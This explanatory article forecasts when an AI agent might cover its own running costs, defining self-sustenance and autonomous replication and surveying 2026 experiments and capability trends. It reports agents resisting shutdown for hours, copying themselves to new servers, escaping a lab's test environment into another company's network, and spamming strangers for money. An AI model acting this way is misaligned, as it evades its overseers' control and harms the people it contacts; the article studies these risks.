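# Forecasting when the first self-sustaining AI agent will appear

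## What counts as a self-sustaining AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model set up to pursue a goal over many steps, through actions such as browsing the web, writing code or making payments. A self-sustaining agent is a running agent that obtains, by its own actions, the money or computing power it needs to continue, with no human paying for it, repairing it or directing it. Forecasters disagree widely about when the first one will appear. Some think it may exist already, while others don't expect one for fifty years, or ever. They disagree partly about the technology, but much of the disagreement comes from people using similar words for different achievements.

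Someone else pays to run an ordinary AI agent. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes an agent as an AI that makes plans, works through tasks with many uncertain steps and acts on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight". An agent can fit that description while a company pays all its bills.

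### Running costs

Between steps, an agent is little more than a set of files on a server. To take a step, a program (the scaffolding) sends the model a text containing the goal, the recent history and the available actions. The model returns the next action, and the program carries it out and repeats the cycle. If the model belongs to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, the company charges for every call. An agent that runs its own copy of a model pays for the hardware instead. The agent also has to pay rent for its server and needs accounts for email, payments and whatever marketplace it works in.

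*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's total cost into five parts: running the model, outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts and retries. The last is easy to forget and can be large, since an agent that keeps repeating the same steps without progress pays for each attempt.

The cost of running an agent varies widely. Qu and colleagues cite a reported cost of about one dollar an hour for MiniMax M2.5, a cheap model, in some configurations, or $24 a day if it runs round the clock. On iLands, a platform launched in July 2026 where agents take paid work from people and from one another, the average agent uses about 23 cents' worth of computing a day. That figure is based on a statement by the founder, Kaixin Tang, reposted by Smith (2026), that agents spend about 230 tokens a day and that 1,000 tokens buy roughly $1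 of computing. (An iLands token is the platform's own unit, not the fragment of a word that AI companies bill for.) Much of the hundredfold gap is presumably due to how often the agent is awake. In *OpenLife*, an experiment with six persistent agents, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) at first woke an agent every five minutes, and dozens of overnight wake-ups at a few cents each used up most of its daily budget.

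### The condition for survival

Suppose an engineer gives a coding agent $50 and then leaves it alone. The agent wins a $40 job building a web page and spends $30 on model calls to finish it, so it now has $60. The $10 profit is small, but the agent can keep running as long as it keeps earning more than it spends.

That is the whole condition: income has to cover costs over time. Qu and colleagues write it as

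E[R] ≥ C_op

where E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, say a week, and C_op is its total operating cost over the same period. The word "expect" hides a difficulty. Suppose clients accept nine pages in ten and pay nothing for the tenth. Average revenue is then $36 a job against $30 of costs, and the inequality holds. But an agent whose very first page fails has $20 left, too little to attempt another, and it stops there. One in ten such agents would end this way, with a business that was profitable on average. A self-sustaining agent therefore needs reserves as well as a margin. Timing adds to the strain. As *TokenBank* (2026), a proposal for financial contracts between agents and AI providers, points out, an agent may have to pay for its model calls before its own customers pay, and it cannot know what next month's calls will cost.

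Runway is the number of days an agent's reserves will last, calculated by dividing its balance by its net daily spending (spending minus income). On 31 July 2026 an iLands agent emailed the philosopher Toby Ord with its accounts. It had 5,163 tokens (about $5.16), was spending about 168 tokens (17 cents) a day, and had no income, which gave it a runway of about 31 days. (The email's subject line gave 49 days, which would require spending of only 105 tokens a day.) With an income of 100 tokens a day, its net spending would fall to 68 tokens and its runway would increase to 76 days. With an income of 168 tokens a day, its runway would be unlimited and it would meet the condition for survival.

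An agent can also make its money last longer by doing less, which makes survival hard to judge. According to PawLogic's launch announcement, *iLands launches* (2026), an agent with an empty balance goes dormant but keeps its history and assets, and anyone can wake it by buying it more tokens. Qu and colleagues accept that a self-funding agent might be profitable only in a narrow line of work, or only some of the time, which seems right. Even a long dormancy is compatible with self-sufficiency if the agent's own money ends it, but not if its owner pays to wake it.

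### Three milestones that people confuse

Covering its own operating costs is the least demanding of three achievements for an agent. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for blockchain-based payment systems for agents, uses "self-sustenance" in this narrow sense, for agents that cover their costs without human intervention instead of depending on human sponsors. The four-level scheme of Qu and colleagues places this at Level 2, which begins when the agent controls its own funds and breaks even. At Level 1, a sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and means of payment.

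A Level 2 agent can still be shut down quickly, however much money it has, because it runs on one host or behind one account that someone else can close. The second milestone is therefore an agent that also replicates and survives unaided. At Level 3, the agent can rent new servers, transfer its keys, memory and policies to them, and resume work there. Its lineage of copies then persists as long as new copies start up faster than hosts and authorities take old ones down. At Level 4, the agent can also rewrite its own strategies, tools and code when platforms change their rules or a source of income ends, testing each change before relying on it.

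Qu and colleagues reserve the term "self-sovereign agent" for a system that can operate without real-time human oversight, acquire and spend enough resources to do without a fixed human sponsor, persist across different infrastructures so that no single party can easily shut it down, and adapt to a changing environment. A self-sustaining agent need not persist across infrastructures, but it does need some ability to adapt, because an agent that nobody repairs has to cope by itself when a website changes its login page.

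Replication also takes more money than survival. The coding agent with $60 could give a copy the same $50 it started with, but it would have $10 left and could not afford its next job. At a profit of $10 a job, it needs two more jobs before it can fund a copy and still afford its next job.

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea behind this second milestone, autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They worked at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following without human help: make money, for instance by freelance work or cybercrime; turn money or other resources into more computing power; install its own weights and scaffolding on new machines and improve itself; and recognise when a strategy is failing and try another.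 The researchers tested four agents, which ran on GPT-4 and an early Claude. The agents completed only the easiest of twelve tasks, and the researchers judged them far from capable of ARA. OpenAI and Anthropic later developed their own variants of the idea to test their models (*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, 2025).

ARA and self-sovereignty are similar, but they define a copy differently. In METR's definition, the system installs its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on new machines. It does not have to steal them from its developer, because the researchers wanted a threshold that would still be useful after a leak or a theft. In the scheme of Qu and colleagues, a copy may consist of code, memory and keys, and rent a commercial model to do its thinking. Such a copy is far easier to make, but also easier to stop,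 because the model's provider can refuse to serve it.

The third milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, is far more demanding. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposed it in January 2026 as a clearer target than "artificial general intelligence". Such a population consists of AI systems, the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. To qualify, it must be able to go on copying itself indefinitely if every human died at once. To stay running, the AI systems would have to operate robots that repair power stations and data centres. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips, and construct new buildings and power plants. Later they would have to do new science to find other materials and energy sources as the old ones ran short.

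Cotra's milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. AI systems might be able to run a power plant while people still run it. If those people then died, the systems might not build the necessary robots in time. Cotra considers this dependence on deployment an advantage, expects AI companies and chip makers to hand over the work soon after AI can do it, and thinks the milestone will more likely than not be reached within ten years. Someone who expects regulation or physical bottlenecks to delay the handover could agree with Cotra about the technology and still forecast a much later date.

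| Milestone | What it must do | What people still supply | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining agent | Obtain enough money or computing power to cover its running costs | Customers, cloud servers, electricity, often the model | A closed account, a lost host or a long run of losses |
| Agent with ARA, or self-sovereign agent | Also copy itself to new machines and adapt to obstacles | Customers or victims, cloud servers, electricity | Takedowns that outpace new copies |
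| Self-sufficient AI population | Also make and maintain chips, power plants and robots | Nothing | Exhausted resources or a physical catastrophe |

The milestones could arrive in a different order from the one in the table. For example, a program that spreads by stealing computing power could replicate for months without paying for anything. It would still count as self-sustaining, because it obtains what it needs by its own actions. ARA is an ability, so a laboratory could find it in a model that never runs outside the laboratory, whereas a self-sustaining agent must actually be running in the outside world.

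### Human help that is easy to miss

An agent at the first milestone still depends on people, because it sells to them and buys from them as a self-employed person does. It can trade with people but not rely on their sponsorship. Hiring someone at the going rate to do a job it cannot do is therefore allowed, while having its developer do that job for free counts as help. Donations are harder to classify. The philosopher Jeff Sebo received more than 50 emails from iLands agents in a week, most of them asking for money as gifts or as payment for services, according to Inc. Russia, citing a report in *Nature*. Under a strict reading of "no human paying for it", only the payments for services would count towards the agent supporting itself.

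The most common hidden help comes at the start, when people provide an agent's accounts and legal identity. Masumori and colleagues opened accounts for their agents, and they report that an agent cannot yet obtain an identity or a wallet by itself because phone checks, CAPTCHAs and sign-up forms are designed for human users. Qu and colleagues are more optimistic about wallets, because whoever holds the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet controls it without having to prove their identity. The two views are largely compatible, since creating the keys is easier than getting ordinary customers to pay into the wallet through marketplaces that check who is selling. The law also does not recognise software as a legal actor, so an agent with a conventional contract or bank account usually has it in somebody else's name. Even in METR's 2023 autonomy tests, most of the accounts were ready-made because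 the agents often failed to create their own.

Seed money and subsidies can be mistaken for earnings. An agent that starts with $600 and spends $15 a day will run for 40 days without earning anything, so surviving to day 39 doesn't show that it can support itself. The figures are from OpenLife, where each agent exhausted its $600 starting balance before earning enough to continue, and the researchers then introduced an allowance of $15 a day. The subsidy on iLands is harder to see. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, enough for 13 to 43 days at average spending, and Tang acknowledged in the statement that Smith reposted that the company was covering much of the computing cost. Tang told *Nature* that users buy about 80% of the agents' tokens, so at most about a fifth can come from the agents' own work, and the starting grants may account for some of that.

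Repairs and prompting are the hardest forms of human help to trace because they don't appear in the accounts. The OpenLife team fixed failures and made changes that the agents requested. It also removed a standing instruction against self-preservation and resource acquisition, and told the agents that they were artificial life. Self-initiated activity rose steeply afterwards, but the team made other changes in the same period and cannot separate their effects. In the METR tests, human overseers rewrote refusals, replacing a sentence such as "I cannot complete this task" with a promise to make a plan. In one run they did this ten times, affecting about 6% of the agent's actions. This was reasonable for a test of ability rather than willingness, but a self-sustaining agent would have no overseer to rewrite its refusals.

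The definition has to allow some human direction, because someone must write the agent's first instructions. Qu and colleagues assume that a developer sets the overall goal, such as steady revenue, and that the agent works out the rest. A workable rule is that people may launch the agent and set its goal, but may not fund, repair or steer it afterward.

### What a forecast is made of

A forecast of the first self-sustaining agent starts with a probability by a date, for example a 25% chance by the end of 2028. Adding later dates, perhaps 50% by the end of 2031 and 75% by the end of 2045, gives a curve that never falls. The median is the date at which the curve reaches 50%, here the end of 2031, and the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to happen by then as not. The middle-half range runs from the 25% date to the 75% date, here the end of 2028 to the end of 2045, and a wider range means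 the forecaster is less sure. The remaining 25% of the probability covers everything later, including never. Someone who sees only a 40% chance that the event will ever happen has no median, but can still estimate when it would happen if it does. A forecast also needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the event has happened. An agent that has covered its costs for a month through an account its developer opened would count under some criteria, while others would require a year of operation or accounts that the agent obtained by itself. Two people with identical expectations about the technology could therefore give medians several years apart because they used different criteria.

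## How close have AI agents come by late 2026?

By early December 2026 several AI agents had earned money on the open internet, but none of the documented cases shows an agent covering its full running costs without a human sponsor. The sums are tiny. One agent sold a book of essays for $5, another wrote an essay for $8, and a third won $6 in online contests. People had supplied each of them with computers, accounts or model access. Few people who run such agents publish financial records, though, so one that breaks even could already exist.

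### Automaton and Conway

On 17 February 2026 Sigil Wen, a Canadian engineer, announced the Automaton on X, describing it as an AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* reproduces the post. According to Banyan Hill's *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines*, an investment newsletter, the project's website said the first Automaton was already earning.

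An Automaton is a program that anyone can download. According to the documentation of Conway Research's *Automaton*, it starts by creating a cryptocurrency wallet and registering with Conway Cloud, Wen's service for renting servers and models. It then carries out its creator's first prompt. As its money runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and wakes less often. Close to zero it does little except look for income, and at zero it stops. An agent with a surplus can rent a server for a copy of itself, fund the copy's wallet and write its first prompt.

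The agent's income is much less well documented than its design. Blockworks' *Thursday links* reported that the wallet held 42.17 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, but that balance doesn't show whether the agent earned the money or Wen deposited it. It would also have covered less than two days of running a cheap model round the clock, at a reported cost of $24 a day.

Wen's remarks suggest that Wen was heavily subsidising the agents. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises an interview from two days after the announcement, in which Wen claimed that thousands of Automatons were running. Wen was adding server credit $1,000 at a time, the agents used it up within minutes, and the bills had maxed out Wen's personal credit cards. Wen was vague about which strategies were making money, arguing that an agent with a profitable approach would not advertise it. Human traders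 keep their methods quiet for the same reason, but the secrecy means outsiders cannot check whether any of the strategies were profitable.

Every Automaton also depends on Wen's company. An explainer republished by the cryptocurrency exchange OKX describes Conway Cloud as closed-source, with a server that relays the agents' model calls for a fee. According to Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objected that agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are hardly sovereign. An agent with these dependencies could still sustain itself, but it can't meet the stronger milestone, which requires that no single company can stop it.

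Fortune Cat, an agent on Conway Cloud, reported in *Surviving as an AI Agent* that it had about $7.61 in credits after running for more than 230 hours. Without knowing its starting balance or income, we can tell only that it had not yet run out.

### OpenLife

The OpenLife experiment has much better records. Masumori and colleagues ran six agents on a mixture of Claude, Gemini, GPT and a small local model for about twelve weeks, from late March to mid-June 2026, and let them choose what to do. An agent that received the full $600 starting balance and then $15 a day from 9 May would have cost about $1,150 by mid-June.

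The return was a single $5 sale. An agent called sami compiled its essays into a short book, *Living AI: 20 Essays*, and put it on a payment platform, where a stranger bought a copy on day 85. Masumori and colleagues call this the first income an OpenLife agent earned on its own, outside any task the team had assigned.

The agent's blog gives a slightly different history. In *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, samiopenlife reports a $50 payment in the second week for building a bot for a client. Perhaps the team arranged that job, which would explain why it doesn't count as the first independent income. The blog's spending total is 79 days at $30 a day, which conflicts with the researchers' figures. Even if both payments count, the agent earned $55 over 85 days, which is about 65 cents a day, or roughly 4% of the allowance.

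The blog is more useful on how the agent's attempts to sell its work failed. A website for programmers banned the agent's account after about 30 days of regular posting, and a similar Japanese site suspended its account there. Every bid it made on one job market for AI agents failed, and its listing on another brought no work. By about day 40 the agent had no working sales channel. Holding money and passwords also made the agents targets. Another OpenLife agent, liv, accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent the email.

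Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents and their surroundings. At first the agents' software couldn't support sustained, self-directed work, but this improved as the team developed it. The agents still had almost no way to earn money on the open internet. The team also noticed that a model that solves assigned problems competently is much worse at finding the problems worth solving to keep itself running. In mid-June the experiment was still continuing on the allowance.

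### The iLands agents

iLands made the same experiment with tens of thousands of agents, at a far lower cost for each. It opened to the public on 27 July 2026 and was showing more than 81,000 active agents on 25 September, according to Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026), which summarises a report in *Nature*. A user without programming skills can give an agent a name, a personality and a purpose. The agents then run on models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

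Over the summer many of them began emailing strangers for work. One asked Adrian Barnett, a statistician in Queensland, for data on possibly fraudulent research papers. Another offered the AI researcher Toby Walsh a portrait for $20, saying the money would help it survive. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes half a dozen offers of research help that its writer received in two days. The founder, Kaixin Tang, says the company neither told the agents to send such messages nor ran a campaign, according to Menow's *À court de tokens, des intelligences artificielles commencent à demander du travail*. That is plausible, because an agent with a shrinking balance and an email account has few other ways to look for customers. iLands later added a way to opt out.

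Most of the known approaches failed. An agent called Yun wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 outside the platform and that its service listing had received no orders in 26 days (Tangermann, 2026, *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*). The co-founder Lijin Chen told *Nature* that she knew of no successful collaboration between an agent and a researcher. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, described the agents as doing useless tasks and then begging for money.

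At least one approach led to a sale. *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes commissioning an essay after seeing an agent's email on X. If the agent kept the whole fee and could buy tokens at 1,000 to the dollar, $8 would cover the average agent's spending on the platform for about 35 days. An iLands agent could therefore support itself with one such customer every five weeks. With 81,000 agents looking for customers, a few may well have done so for a while.

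They would have managed it only at prices that the company subsidises. The fifth of the agents' tokens that users don't buy also doesn't prove that the agents earned anything, because starting grants alone could account for it. An agent active since launch day would have used about 13,800 tokens by 25 September, and the smallest starting grant, 3,000 tokens, is more than a fifth of that.

### The agent whose owner had "died"

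In November 2026 a developer known on X as Vechen left a letter on the screen of a virtual Mac, telling Gemini 4 Neon, one of Google's models, that the computer's owner had died. OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다* reports that Vechen also told the agent that it needed nobody's permission. The press reports are based on Vechen's own posts.

Within about 15 minutes the agent had found an empty account, a credit card that no longer worked, a software subscription with ten days left and a server it would lose in 29 days. It opened a cryptocurrency wallet and started more than 40 subagents, which entered online contests for work made by AI. Their entries included a chess program that fits into four kilobytes. The first prize arrived about 30 hours after the letter. Soha's *Chủ nhân giả vờ qua đời, Gemini AI tự mở ví tiền* reports total winnings of two 3 USDC prizes and a balance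 of about $5.52 afterwards.

This agent went from an empty wallet to income faster than any other described here, and by Vechen's account nobody gave it a task in the first 24 hours. But the set-up encouraged this behaviour. The agent ran on Vechen's own software, which lets an agent schedule its own work and rewrite its own code, and a letter about a dead owner is an obvious cue to think about survival. Vechen reported that Claude Fable 5.2 and two GPT-6.2 models declined to carry on independently in the same situation, so the result depended on this model's willingness as well as its ability.

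The winnings come to less than $5 a day. Running more than 40 agents on a leading model would ordinarily cost far more, but Neon didn't have to pay because it had inherited the computer, the subscriptions and a logged-in email account. Some of its backup services stopped when the Google Cloud account had a payment problem. Vechen eventually shut the agent down, though Soha reports that it kept running for 13 hours after the first attempts to restrict it. A fairer test would have let the ten days and then the 29 days run out, to see whether the agent could replace what it had inherited.

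### Smaller experiments

Other agents have earned similar amounts over longer periods. *I am an autonomous AI agent*, a post by a self-described autonomous agent, reports earning $54 in ten weeks from two sales of a $27 pack of instructions for coding software. That is about 77 cents a day, which would cover the average iLands agent's running costs three times over but only 3% of the cost of running a cheap model around the clock. Whether such an income can support an agent therefore depends mostly on how much computing the agent needs to earn it. An agent that wakes less often spends less but has fewer chances to find and answer customers.

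Several of these products are about AI agents themselves. The OpenLife book and the $8 essay are about being one, and the AI operator of Running Unattended, a business with a $100 prepaid card and a target of $10,000 in 60 days, sells a $39 guide to running an agent like itself. The business had no revenue by the end of its second day, and its operator had found another AI-run business that sold similar kits and still showed no revenue after about 200 days. People may buy one or two such products out of curiosity, but it's hard to see thousands of agents supporting themselves by selling them.

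Failures are easier to find. On the platform build or die, agents run on a deposit until it is gone, and the platform's list of dead agents, *The Graveyard*, had 66 entries by May 2026. One agent had woken 950 times without anyone calling the service it offered. Another had received five calls, all free. Users shut down some agents before their money ran out, including one whose service had just received its first call. Because the list includes only dead agents, it leaves out any that are doing well.

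An older project, Spore.fun, may have come closer. Since 2024 it has run agents that hold their own wallets, create successors, and issue cryptocurrency tokens to pay for their computing. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) cites a study in which some of these agents survived and others went extinct under real market pressure. An agent that lived on its token sales for months would meet the condition for survival, as long as nobody was paying its other bills. But its income would presumably come from speculators and might disappear when they lost interest in new tokens.

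Researchers who build the financial infrastructure for self-sustaining agents don't yet claim to have produced one. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent whose account pays a compulsory charge in every cycle and which stops if the balance falls too low. A patron had paid the agent's bills up to that point, and the paper lists an agent that also earns enough to cover its costs as future work. In *We Went Looking for the Agentic Web*, Zinner (2026) found only a handful of operations in which an agent held a continuing job, made decisions with consequences and left records that outsiders could inspect. Most of the other operations examined published no history of their decisions or mistakes. This shortage of records weakens any claim about whether an agent has become self-sustaining.

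### Why good work doesn't guarantee a surplus

Controlled tests give a more favourable picture of what agents could earn. In 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI-run businesses, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose products, set prices and dealt with customers, while people restocked the shelves. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked the model into discounts and it sold some goods below cost. In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models with better business software largely eliminated loss-making weeks.

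Simulated shops have been even more profitable. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was finishing with about $8,000 on average. These models could probably run a real shop well if somebody else set it up. In both the office and the simulation, though, people had chosen the business and supplied the starting money, and in the office they had also supplied the customers.

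Progress on freelance work has been even faster. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents complete real freelance projects, in fields such as design and data analysis, at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, a sixteenfold increase, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

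In the index, the agent receives a project with a clear brief and all the necessary files. This leaves out the hardest part of freelancing, which is finding the client, winning the job and getting paid, so the index doesn't show that an agent can now live as a freelancer.

Suppose an agent charges $100 for a job, spends $30 on model calls to do it, and is paid only by the 41.3% of clients it satisfies. Its average income is $41.30 a job, a profit of $11.30. If it wins one bid in 40 and each bid costs 50 cents to write, each job costs another $20 to find, and the agent loses $8.70 a job on average. On an actual marketplace it would probably do worse, because clients would leave bad reviews for the 59% of jobs that failed and the agent would win fewer bids.

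Better models would raise the success rate, but they wouldn't necessarily reduce the other obstacles. The OpenLife agent lost its accounts on two websites and won none of its bids, and it isn't clear that a higher score on the index would have prevented either. Agents also face competition. Tangermann points out that a publisher who wanted AI-written articles could produce them free with ChatGPT, so an agent that resells a model's work needs to add something its customers can't easily get from the model directly. If it does, other agents can copy it and charge less.

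For these reasons, a single sale is weak evidence of self-sufficiency, and even a profitable month isn't conclusive. Stronger evidence would be a complete record of income and costs over many months in which the agent replaced lost customers and closed accounts by itself. On the other hand, the sums required are small. An agent that needs only a few dollars a month could earn them in a small niche, and the freelance results suggest that many agents now have the skills to do so.

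### Copying to new machines

Laboratory tests up to 2026 show that agents can do much of the work of replication when people set up the conditions for it. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) found that 11 of the 32 AI systems it tested could produce a working copy of themselves. RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published the same year, divides replication into component skills. The best models passed the tests for many of these skills, but they had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

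Such tests leave out most of what makes replication hard in practice. The testers supply the first machine, and usually the access and the instruction to replicate. The copy doesn't have to pay for itself, and nobody is trying to find and remove it. A success therefore shows that a system can copy itself under favourable conditions, but not that a population of copies would survive.

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) addresses the economic side. After a human launches the first agent, the agents buy servers and start new agents on them. The researchers ran the real software against replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server market, before any full-scale live deployment. These tests can expose design faults cheaply, but they can't show how real hosting companies would respond.

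Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Vechen claims that Gemini 4 Neon copied itself to two servers in the test with the letter and made another working copy in a separate test on 24 and 25 November, according to EconoTimes' *Gemini 4 Neon Made Server Copies in Two Tests, Developer Says*. If the claim is true, an agent has copied its software and memory to other machines without being asked. It still relied on Google to run the model and on accounts it had inherited.

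In 2026, agents escaped from OpenAI's internal testing environment and entered the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any human's knowledge. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* points out that they did not copy their weights or look for replacement computing power, and that they ran on OpenAI's hardware throughout. They had the skill to break into another company's networks, but nothing they did would have kept them running after OpenAI switched them off.

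### Which milestone has been met?

On the public evidence, no agent has met the least demanding milestone, which is covering its own running costs without a sponsor. An iLands agent with a few loyal customers may have covered its costs at the platform's subsidised prices, and a forecaster with lenient resolution criteria might accept that. Agents have shown several components of autonomous replication and adaptation, but none has shown all of them together, and agents are far from forming a self-sufficient population.

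| Case | Accounts and access | Seed money or subsidy | Repairs and direction | Income against costs | Milestone met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton, February 2026 | Agent makes its own wallet; Conway supplies servers and models | Wen bought server credit | Creator writes the first prompt; later help unclear | No accounts that show a surplus | None shown |
| OpenLife, March to June 2026 | Team opened the accounts | $600, then $15 a day | Team fixed failures and changed the software | $5, or $55 with the client's job, against about $1,150 | None |
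| iLands, from July 2026 | Platform supplies them | Starting tokens, user purchases and cheap computing | Users choose each agent's purpose | One $8 sale could cover about 35 days at subsidised prices | None shown; break-even possible at those prices |
| "Owner died" test, November 2026 | Inherited from the developer | Inherited computer and subscriptions | Developer wrote the letter and the software | $6 against unknown but probably much higher costs | None; copying reported |
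| Project Vend, 2025 | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Starting money, premises and model | People restocked the shop and improved its software | A loss at first, then mostly profitable weeks | None |
| Laboratory replication tests, to 2026 | Testers | Testers paid for everything | Testers set the task | No income required | Parts of ARA only |

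## How is evidence turned into a date?

No AI agent has been documented covering its own costs, so forecasters have no earlier success to extrapolate from. Instead, they measure something related, such as the length of tasks that models can complete, and estimate when it will reach the level a self-sustaining agent needs. The choice of that level, such as whether an agent must satisfy 75% or 95% of its clients, often affects the date more than the measurement does, though the measurement gets most of the attention.

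### Extending the time-horizon trend

Forecasts usually start from the time horizon, which Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) as a way to compare models with people. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives a model each task six times, and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

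METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon as a measure of task difficulty, though people often mistake it for the length of time an agent can run unattended. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people do. METR also doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. An agent that supports itself with four-hour jobs could therefore run for years with a fairly short horizon, as long as the jobs keep coming. But building up the business and rescuing it when an account closes is more like a single long task.

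The horizon has grown quickly. METR (2026) recalculated the trend in January with more tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours in the spring, the longest that METR's tasks could then measure reliably.

METR extended the chart in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). An earlier chart showed a doubling about every four months. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models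 remain weaker at judgement than at coding.

To get a date from such a trend, a forecaster chooses a target horizon and counts the doublings needed to reach it:

waiting time = D × log₂(H_target / H_now)

where D is the doubling time, H_now is the present horizon and H_target is the horizon required. Suppose that setting up a small freelance business would take a person 160 hours, about a working month, and that an agent needs an even chance of managing it. From 12 hours in February 2026, that is 3.7 doublings. A doubling time of 89 days puts the date in January 2027, 131 days puts it in June 2027, and 196 days in February 2028.

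The starting value is even less certain than the doubling time. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). At a doubling time of 131 days, the bottom of that interval gives November 2027 and the top gives July 2026, which has already passed. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). One reason is that METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

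Recent extrapolations have tended to predict slower progress than occurred. In January 2026 Cotra's median guess for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Opus 4.6 got halfway there within weeks, and by March Cotra thought the forecast much too conservative. The UK AI Security Institute also underestimated progress on hacking tasks, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Its estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026, and two new models then beat the faster trend. Even so, the institute says its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

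The trend may also be changing. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives another reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth. An agent that reliably notices and fixes its own mistakes can, in principle, complete a task of any length, so at some point each doubling of task length becomes easier than the last. Growth could instead slow, for instance if AI companies can no longer increase spending on training as quickly.

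A bigger problem for this forecast is that METR's tasks are not much like running a business. Most are software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR compares the model with a newly hired person who doesn't know the project. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the original paper's list of differences from real work: the tasks involve no other agents, seldom require careful use of a limited resource, and rarely penalize a mistake. A self-sustaining agent has competitors and a small balance, and it could lose the account it gets paid through after one mistake.

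Workplace data suggest how large the difference might be. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for flawed tasks and tools. Horizons projected from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would delay the date by about 22 months if each doubling takes 131 days. Naam thinks the gap is growing.

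OpenAI's own figures suggest faster progress. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents were better at the longer tasks in October than at the shorter ones in March, which implies that the length of task they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months.

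### When would income overtake costs?

A time horizon says nothing about money, so a second method estimates when an agent's expected income will exceed its costs. The following model is only an illustration, with invented prices. Suppose reliability halves with each further h hours of task length. The chance of success on a job that would take a person t hours is then

P = 2^(−t/h)

and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. Take a four-hour job and a horizon of eight hours, which is below the best benchmark results because paid work is messier than a test. The agent succeeds about 71% of the time. If the job pays $40 on success and costs $30 to attempt, average income is $28.30 and the agent loses about $1.70 a job.

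To break even, the agent has to succeed 75% of the time, which requires a horizon of about 9.6 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon would grow from 8 hours to 9.6 in about five weeks. But suppose the agent also spends $10 on failed bids for every job it wins. Each job then costs $40 and pays at most $40, so the agent has to succeed every time to break even, and in this model no horizon is long enough for that. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the cost of failed bids, which nobody has measured well.

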